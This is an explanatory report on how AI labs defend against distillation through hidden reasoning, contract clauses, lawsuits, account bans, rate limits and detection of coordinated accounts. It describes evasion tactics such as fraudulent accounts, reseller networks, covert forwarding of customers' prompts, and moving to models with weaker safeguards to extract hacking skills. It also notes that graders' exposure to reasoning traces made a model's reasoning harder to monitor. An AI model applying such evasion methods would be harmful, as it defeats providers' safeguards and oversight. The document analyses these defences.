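The evidence so far suggests that altering outputs makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. A copier that gets summaries has to do more processing and may need more reinforcement learning, which a serious lab would do anyway. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also judged current defences insufficient. Javaheri and colleagues think a lab trying to prevent copying would do better to look for patterns across many requests, which is closer to detecting suspicious accounts than to changing what each customer sees.

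Refusing to answer at all is more effective, but it is practical in only a few subjects. Claude Fable 5 blocks many questions about cybersecurity. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this foiled a rival's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills. Most customers can do without answers about hacking, but a lab that refused to help with mathematics or ordinary programming would lose much of its business.

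### What customers and researchers lose

Customers can read summaries more quickly than full reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly also stop leaks of passwords and other secrets, which models sometimes repeat from their training data in their reasoning. But a company that builds an agent on a closed model now has less information for working out why the agent failed. It can see what the agent did and read a short account of its reasoning, written by a different model. VentureBeat described the choice as between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one that a business can use with more confidence.

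Outside safety researchers lose a source of evidence when labs hide a model's reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that labs need to prevent distillation but counted losing sight of the model's reasoning, including its connector text, as a drawback. Anthropic's own report shows why outsiders might want to see that reasoning. Anthropic disclosed that its training had accidentally exposed reasoning traces to the systems that score the model, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

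Hiding the traces from customers had therefore not protected the traces from the training pressure that OpenAI gave as a reason for hiding o1's. Outsiders learned of the problem because Anthropic chose to report it. With access to the raw traces, they could have looked for signs of it themselves, although traces are imperfect evidence. When Anthropic still showed Claude's reasoning in full, it warned that models very often make decisions based on factors they don't mention in their reasoning.

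Researchers can still study the raw traces of open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. They can't easily check whether their findings apply to the most capable models.

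## Contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs

Anyone who opens an account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google agrees to a contract that forbids using the service to build a rival model. Unlike summaries or altered traces, this term costs the lab almost nothing and doesn't make the product worse.

### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individuals to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Business customers sign a separate agreement. The May 2025 version forbids them to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. They may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service.

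Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader in one respect. A customer may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", whether or not that involves training a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools, but not general chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The article also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is hard to reconcile with the permission for classifiers, because a company that trains a sentiment classifier on reviews labelled by Claude is using those labels as training targets.

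Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids developers from building models that compete with the Gemini API or similar services. SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence) now sells the Grok models that Elon Musk's company xAI developed, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) is the strictest of the four. Its business customers may not train any AI system, competing or not, on Grok's output unless their order form allows it.

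| Company | What business customers may not do | Exceptions | Who else the terms cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop models that compete with its products and services | In-house classifiers and similar models; fine-tuning OpenAI's models | The customer's own users |
| Anthropic | Use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model | Anything Anthropic expressly approves | Customers may not help anyone else do it |
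| Google | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None listed | Nobody named in this clause |
| SpaceXSI | Train any AI system on outputs | Anything the order form allows | The customer's own users, whom it must bind by contract |

None of these clauses defines competition precisely. OpenAI sells chatbots, coding agents and much else, so almost any general-purpose language model could count as a competitor. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms and found that they varied substantially.

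### Meta's Llama licence

A company that releases an open-weight model can attach a licence to the download. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using the models' outputs to train any other AI model, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed this, but developers who distribute the new model must begin its name with "Llama". The same rule appears in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

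Meta was not selling access to Llama the way OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, so it had less to lose from copying, and the naming rule gave it free advertising. It also had little chance of enforcing a ban, because it can't see a model's prompts or outputs once someone has downloaded it.

Developers have not always followed even the naming rule. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's reasoning and released it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although the rule requires the name to begin with "Llama". Meta is not known to have sued.

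DeepSeek released R1 itself under a licence that expressly permits distillation. A follower can therefore train on R1's reasoning traces without breaking any contract.

### Why a lab might lose in court

The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that these terms are much weaker than they look. At the time, AI companies had suspended accounts to enforce the terms but had not gone to court.

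If a company buys a million answers from a frontier lab and trains a competing chatbot on them, the lab probably can't sue for copyright infringement. The US Copyright Office has concluded that a work produced by a machine has no human author and therefore no copyright, and a federal appeals court took the same view in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated image. A customer who edits an answer heavily might own the copyright in the edits, but the lab would not. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign the customer whatever rights they have in the output.

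The lab can still sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state claims that amount to copyright under another name. The lyrics website Genius lost a case against Google for this reason. Genius suspected Google of displaying lyrics copied from its pages, so it varied the style of its apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the songs, so it sued over its terms of service. In 2022 an appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim, even though Genius had good evidence of copying, much like the evidence a lab might get from a watermark.

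In 2024 a federal judge in California similarly dismissed X Corp.'s claims against Bright Data, a company that collects posts from X. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. An influential 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, enforced a software licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory, even though nobody could own the listings. The court reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. It is therefore uncertain whether courts would enforce a clause against training. Lemley and Henderson thought courts would be less likely to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful uses.

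The reasoning in *ProCD* also limits how much a contract can protect, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer posts a thousand of Claude's answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. OpenAI and SpaceXSI try to extend their terms to their customers' users, but neither can bind everyone who later reads the text. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as a route that labs still struggle to block. A lab could sue a buyer for persuading a customer to break the contract, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about the contract and intended the breach.

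### What a lab could recover

If a lab won, it would have to show how much money the breach cost it. A rival's model also depends on chips, engineers, algorithms and other data, and there is no reliable way to say what share of its sales came from any copied answers.

Anthropic's contract limits what it could recover from a customer that breaks the ban. Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and damages are capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $2 million on Claude and used the answers to build a successful competitor would owe Anthropic at most $2 million. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives OpenAI more protection. The bar on claiming lost profits doesn't apply when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

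Anthropic might get around its limit on damages by proving fraud. In 2025 California's Supreme Court considered a similar limit in a case where a barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of offering a copy of the sauce to the company's main customer. The court held that a contract can limit damages for a pure breach of contract but not for wilful injury. Customers who opened accounts under false names would therefore be in a worse position than those who used their own names and ignored the clause against training on outputs.

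Both labs can also ask a judge for an injunction, which may be worth more than damages. It could stop a company from using the service or selling the model, but it wouldn't help much once thousands of people had downloaded the parameters.

Enforcement abroad is even harder. Anthropic's terms send most disputes outside Europe to arbitration in San Francisco. Arbitration may help against a Chinese company, because China has signed a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, while its courts seldom enforce American court judgments. But Anthropic would first have to prove who was behind the accounts. A company that reached Claude through a reseller could say it never agreed to the contract, and a Chinese court could refuse on public policy grounds to enforce the award.

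### The case for taking the clauses seriously

The best reply to Lemley and Henderson is that a clause can be useful even if the lab never wins in court. It gives the lab a clear right to close an account. A large American company is also unlikely to build a product on a use that the terms openly prohibit, since its investors or customers might ask where the training data came from.

Courts have sometimes enforced terms against data collection, too. The analytics company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the federal law against hacking. But in November 2022 a judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting the profiles.

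A lab could add a claim for theft of trade secrets. A model's ordinary answers are weak candidates for trade secrets, since the lab sells them to anyone who pays, and federal law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. But in *Compulife v. Newman*, the federal appeals court that covers Florida held that a competitor can steal a trade secret by using a bot to take a huge number of individually public facts. The facts in that case were insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time on a website. A lab might argue that its model's behaviour is similar, because millions of answers reveal much more than a few do.

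Hidden reasoning traces seem a better basis for a trade secret claim than visible outputs, because the lab keeps the traces secret. Showing users summaries instead of the traces may therefore help a lab more legally than technically, because a company that set out to reconstruct the traces would find it harder to argue that it had only used the product normally.

Laws on computer access help most after a lab has banned someone. Breaking a website's terms is not usually hacking by itself, but in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an appeals court held in 2016 that a company broke the federal hacking law when it kept accessing Facebook's site after Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Facebook won only about $80,000 in damages. An award of that size would matter little to a rival lab, although the threat of criminal charges might worry its executives.

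Together these claims make the "mirage" argument less convincing when a company lies about its identity or returns after a ban. They are of little use against an honest customer that trains on answers it paid for, or someone who finds those answers on the web.

### What the ROSS ruling settles

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool. ROSS had wanted to license material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, which refused to supply a competitor. ROSS then obtained training material from a contractor who had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. The court held that this was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

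In the Thomson Reuters case, a company copied a competitor's text to train a competing product. People had written the headnotes it copied, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce. To bring a similar copyright claim over ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would first have to show that the answers are protected by copyright and that it owns the copyright. The ruling doesn't decide whether a contract can forbid training on text that nobody owns.

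The ruling against ROSS also leaves open whether labs may train generative models on copyrighted work. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI. In June 2025, two California judges had ruled that AI companies' training was fair use, though one of them thought such copying would often be illegal. A broader ruling against ROSS might have been worse for the labs than for the companies that copy them, because the labs have trained on far more of other people's text.

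### How labs have enforced the clauses

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a court enforcing one of these clauses against a rival AI developer. Labs have mostly enforced them by cutting off access.

In the most prominent case, WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5's launch, in "direct violation" of its terms. According to WIRED's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests.

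Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. Its clause forbids using Claude to build a competing product by any means, so using it to help engineers write code could be a breach. The cut-off is very unlikely to have delayed GPT-5, which came out on 7 August, but it shows that a lab can act on a broad clause in a day, without proving distillation or persuading a judge.

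American labs seem to train on one another's outputs. In April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He said AI companies generally did this and, when pressed, answered "partly". The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, so the jury did not have to decide whether xAI had broken OpenAI's terms.

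Chinese researchers have also been open about training on American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, described an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan wrote that they had used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Researchers who publish such methods under their own names evidently have little fear of being sued. OpenAI did not sue DeepSeek despite its suspicions about R1, and Altman said in February 2025 that it had no plans to.

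The clauses therefore seem to restrain the followers that least need it. A cautious American start-up may avoid training on Claude's answers and lose a few months. A Chinese lab with little business in the United States can ignore the contract unless Anthropic catches it doing so. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### From contracts to sanctions

When a contract can't stop developers from training on a model's outputs, a government can still act. In July 2026, officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and complained about developers collecting output from American models. The US officials warned that some of this could amount to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made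 no concrete commitments.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and if nobody owns a model's answers, it is unclear what a company steals by training on them. The Chinese government also has its own reason to encourage distillation, which can produce smaller models that are cheaper to run in factories. In January, eight Chinese agencies issued a manufacturing policy that supported distillation, though it didn't tell companies to copy American models.

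The Trump administration became more confrontational later that month. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that built models on "theft", and said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark alone would not prove theft. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports both statements.

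The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Ten days later, Martindale reported that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Existing law provides for sanctions over significant thefts of trade secrets, and Congress has considered a more specific law. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would have the government identify foreign entities that improperly extract the capabilities of closed American models, and would allow sanctions against them. Sanctions would avoid most of the problems with contracts, because the government wouldn't have to show that the accused company had agreed to any terms or calculate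 the American lab's losses. They could also cut the accused company off from American suppliers and banks.

How much this would slow Chinese labs depends on how much they rely on distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese labs have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. The evidence on R1 supports their view, at least for reasoning. Fedasiuk expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

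Fedasiuk proposes punishing fraud rather than banning distillation. Every lab distils models, including its own, and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a general ban would be unenforceable. It would also protect two or three frontier labs while hurting every other developer. Fraud is easier to define, and punishing it doesn't depend on anyone owning the answers.

### The charge of hypocrisy

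Many writers and publishers have little sympathy when the labs complain about others training on their models' outputs. The labs trained those models on enormous quantities of other people's text, usually without asking, and the models couldn't produce their outputs without it. The labs argued that this copying was fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books.

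The labs can answer that their customers agreed to a contract, whereas most authors never had one with OpenAI. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a model trained on Claude's answers may lack Claude's safeguards, and that it can't monitor how people use such a model. The concern is fair for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't explain why the clause covers only competing models, since Anthropic can't monitor a summariser trained on Claude's outputs either.

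Many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying, and AI labs have been accused of breaking them. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over its user agreement, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic responded that the dispute belonged in federal court because copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. If courts generally accept that argument, a company that trains on Claude's answers could use it against Anthropic.

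## Account bans, regional blocks and rate limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

A contract term against training rival models is useful mainly because it lets a lab close an account without going to court. But the lab has to identify rivals' accounts, and a company that wants to copy a model can sign up under false names or buy access from a reseller. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore checked customers' identities, refused customers from some countries, capped how much each account can use, and looked for groups of accounts that behave alike.

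### Who may open an account

Neither company offers its models in China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. But Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said nothing had changed for its customers in China.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations. A representative must submit a government ID from a country that OpenAI serves, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Some developers had to pass the check to use o3, released that month, or to see summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies. It didn't mention distillation, but it had complained about DeepSeek less than three months earlier.

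Because an ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, opening verified accounts in bulk is expensive. Verifying 25,000 organisations within three months would require IDs from 25,000 people. Fraudsters can get false or borrowed documents, but these cost more than an email address.

Anthropic originally restricted access by customer location, so a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic excluded any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country. It argued that such customers might have to share data with their governments, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

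Unlike a contract term, this measure costs the lab money. It works against companies that sign up under their own names, but a company already hiding its identity can ignore it.

### What rate limits are for

A rate limit caps how many requests or how much text an account may use in a given period. Labs set these limits mainly because they don't have enough chips. When ChatGPT's new image generator became very popular in March 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's chips were melting and that it would temporarily limit requests. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to subscriptions that include Claude Code, its programming agent. Some subscribers had been running the agent around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Anthropic also complained that people were sharing and reselling accounts. It expected the new limits to affect fewer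 than 5% of subscribers.

Labs also raise usage limits when they get more chips. Anthropic announced higher limits in 2026 together with a deal for computing power from SpaceX. New chips would be no reason to raise the limits if their main purpose were to stop copying.

Rate limits make copying somewhat harder, but only as a side effect. API customers usually get higher limits as they spend more, whereas a lab trying to hold back a rich competitor would do the opposite. In 2025 even Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day, though customers would usually have reached a separate cap on the amount of text first.

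### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (presumably one prompt and its reply each) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted help with coding and with agents that use software tools. DeepSeek was more interested in reasoning and also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

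Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence from IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival with working accounts can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately. The regional block was meant to keep MiniMax out altogether, but in this case it delayed MiniMax's access to the new model by at most a day.

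DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples (800,000) it had used to teach R1's reasoning to a smaller model. The s1 experiment showed that a few well-chosen examples can help a lot, but this number of exchanges doesn't suggest that DeepSeek depended on Claude. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a broader complaint, telling US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*.

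Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter's contents for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

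By September the numbers were much higher. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times its February figure. It also accused Zhipu (known outside China as Z.AI), the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime, and accused MiniMax again.

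The periods in the June letter and the September report overlap, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added. But at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were not in the June count. Either most of the copying happened after Anthropic wrote to the Senate, or Anthropic had missed much of it and found it later. Either explanation suggests that its bans had not been very effective up to that point.

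These figures are all Anthropic's own attributions, and it has not published the data behind them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, a Washington think tank sympathetic to Anthropic's concerns, describes the earlier figures as allegations by the provider. Anthropic also has an interest beyond protecting its product, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and is therefore not evidence that the restrictions have failed.

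### How the accused responded

Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters. It also had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the accusation a day later. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have publicly answered the February accusations.

Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, defended them. He told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

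US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. In response, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The second argument is hard to dispute, since Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, but it doesn't address Anthropic's more specific complaint about false identities and fraudulent accounts.

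### Why a cap on each account does little

The June figures show that a copier needs little from any one account. The campaign used 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. On average, that is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day. A student revising for an exam might easily send that many prompts, and a programmer using an agent might send far more.

Anthropic's other disclosures allow similar calculations:

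| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Moonshot | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |

Activity varied widely around these averages. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent about 860 prompts, roughly 33 times the average in the June letter. That is still less than one prompt a minute, well under the old cap of 50 a minute. Some accounts probably did much more than others, and some may have existed for only part of the 45 days. If the typical account lasted nine days before Anthropic banned it, about 5,000 would have been active at any one time, each sending 128 prompts a day.

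Suppose that a copier wants *V* exchanges in total, that the lab allows each account *c* exchanges a day, and that an account survives for *T* days before the lab bans it. The copier then needs at least

*N* = *V* / (*cT*)

accounts. For 28.8 million exchanges, with a cap of 100 a day and accounts that survive all 45 days, *N* is 6,400. If the lab lowers the cap to 20, *N* rises to 32,000. But the lab could also get to 32,000 by keeping the cap at 100 and banning accounts after nine days. The lower cap would infuriate honest customers, most of whom would never notice the faster bans. Identity checks help in a different way, by making each of the *N* accounts more expensive.

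A campaign as large as Alibaba's can also collect a lot of data before anyone reacts. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, enough to match DeepSeek's 800,000 examples in about 30 hours. A single account making 26 exchanges a day could collect 1,000 examples, the size of the set used to train s1, in about 38 days, and customers wouldn't tolerate a rate limit low enough to prevent that. Training an agent takes many more exchanges, since a single coding task may involve dozens of them. That is probably one reason the campaigns were so large, and their size gives a lab more opportunity to notice them.

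### Looking for patterns across accounts

A lab is more likely to catch someone copying its model by comparing accounts than by examining them one at a time. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

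Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, to look for such signs. It said in its September report that it now tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of them together. Banning accounts one by one works badly because the reseller opens more. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

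Banning even a large group of accounts may not stop a rival. Alibaba mainly used two pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a lab that finds one copier may find others by accident.

Copying is harder to detect when the requests come from real people. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' prompts to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot's 300,000 requests in ten days were forwarded in this way. Such traffic is as varied as any other company's, because customers ask about whatever they are working on. Some customers had included passwords and confidential documents in their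 prompts, not knowing that an American company was receiving them.

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it had to send Claude fewer queries itself. To stop this, Anthropic would have to find the intermediaries that record and sell the conversations, since it can't do so by watching SenseTime's accounts.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers. A classifier that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and nearly 100,000 other accounts, so about four in five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented, but copiers will be a small minority at any popular service, so a lab that banned every suspicious account would mostly ban honest customers.

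Anthropic bans accounts when it is confident that they are part of a campaign. For weaker signals, such as signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity and ban those who don't. This seems a sensible compromise, because the check takes an honest customer a few minutes but forces someone running thousands of accounts to produce thousands of convincing identities. Anthropic has also tightened checks on student, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

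Labs can also share what they find. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators, the traces that identify a group of accounts, to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. If Anthropic bans a reseller that OpenAI still serves, the reseller's customers can keep copying an American model of similar quality. Sharing indicators can help labs ban the reseller at the same time, leaving it with nothing to sell until it opens new accounts.

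Keeping a model from the public is still the most effective measure. Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, although these were its most capable models. Few labs could afford to restrict every model this way.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The strongest evidence that these measures slow followers is a Reuters story from 26 November 2026, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two of its unnamed sources, described as familiar with the matter, said that Z.AI had planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI did not immediately respond.

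The claim is plausible because someone close to Z.AI has little reason to exaggerate how much the company depended on copying American models. Such dependence is embarrassing and could invite sanctions. The claim also fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills.

But the safeguards caused only a short delay. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, which would make it one or two months late, and the safeguards were only part of the reason. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November. A lab that scales up that much may well miss its deadline even without Anthropic's safeguards. Z.AI also said that a new design allowed GLM-5.4 to perform as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, so its customers may not have lost much while they waited for GLM-5.5.

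Reuters' source also did not say which "safeguards" had caused trouble. The term covers bans and identity checks as well as summarised reasoning and other changes to a model's outputs, so some of the effect may come from measures unrelated to who can open an account.

Someone familiar with Moonshot similarly said that the safeguards had slowed that lab's work, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The article doesn't specify by how much.

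A new American rule on chips makes any later delays harder to interpret. Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November, companies have needed an American licence to supply data centres that provide Chinese firms with more than a certain amount of computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. A cluster just below that size would be larger than the one DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning, but less than a twentieth the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

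The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its story, so it can't explain much of the delay before then, unless data centres had started turning Chinese customers away in advance. It could matter a lot more from now on, and one source told Reuters that it might delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects a gap of a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027.

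Moonshot's six extra months would therefore result from losing chips, even though the same article discussed distillation. According to Constantin, Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad, and it has been looking for more capacity in Europe. Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The safeguards are a more likely explanation if both labs end up equally late than if only Moonshot is late, but two companies are too few to separate the causes confidently.

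### The move to Google's models

Constantin wrote, citing Reuters, that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter who said many Chinese developers were turning to the latest Gemini models.

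These reports suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures have an effect, since a lab has no reason to change its source of training data if the old one still works well. But improvements in Google's models may also be part of the reason for switching. Moonshot's source said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive substitutes, so some developers might have switched even without Anthropic's bans.

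The move also limits how much the crackdown can slow Chinese labs as a group. As with hidden reasoning traces, a follower loses only what it can't get from the best model it can still copy. The loss might be large for a specialised skill that only Claude has, but very small for mathematics or everyday programming.

Zhipu had done much the same on a smaller scale. Fable's restrictions on hacking questions frustrated Zhipu's researchers, and Anthropic then observed them switching to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards. They mainly targeted the other lab's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

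Anthropic still benefits when copiers leave, because it stops using scarce computing power on customers who may have paid with stolen cards and stops helping competitors imitate the coding skills it sells. But the copiers then move to Google. To slow Chinese labs as a group, Google and Meta would have to make their models about as hard to copy as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even then, anyone could download the best open-weight models and train on their outputs.

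## How long leads lasted under the different measures

In three of the cases so far, outsiders can tell how long followers took to match a result that a lab had partly withheld. The other measures applied to many models at once, so there is no single match to time.

| Case | What the lab withheld | What stayed visible | Time to the first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Architecture, data, compute, training method | Scores, the shape of a scaling curve, the model's replies | 11 to 12 months |
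| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 (the closest parallel to DeepMind's embargo on papers) | The code, for six months | A paper describing the method | about 4 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Training method, raw reasoning traces | Scores, plots without compute figures, a handful of traces | 69 days, or 130 days to reach the full o1's level |
| Gemini and Claude, from May 2025 | Raw reasoning traces | Summaries and answers | no single match |
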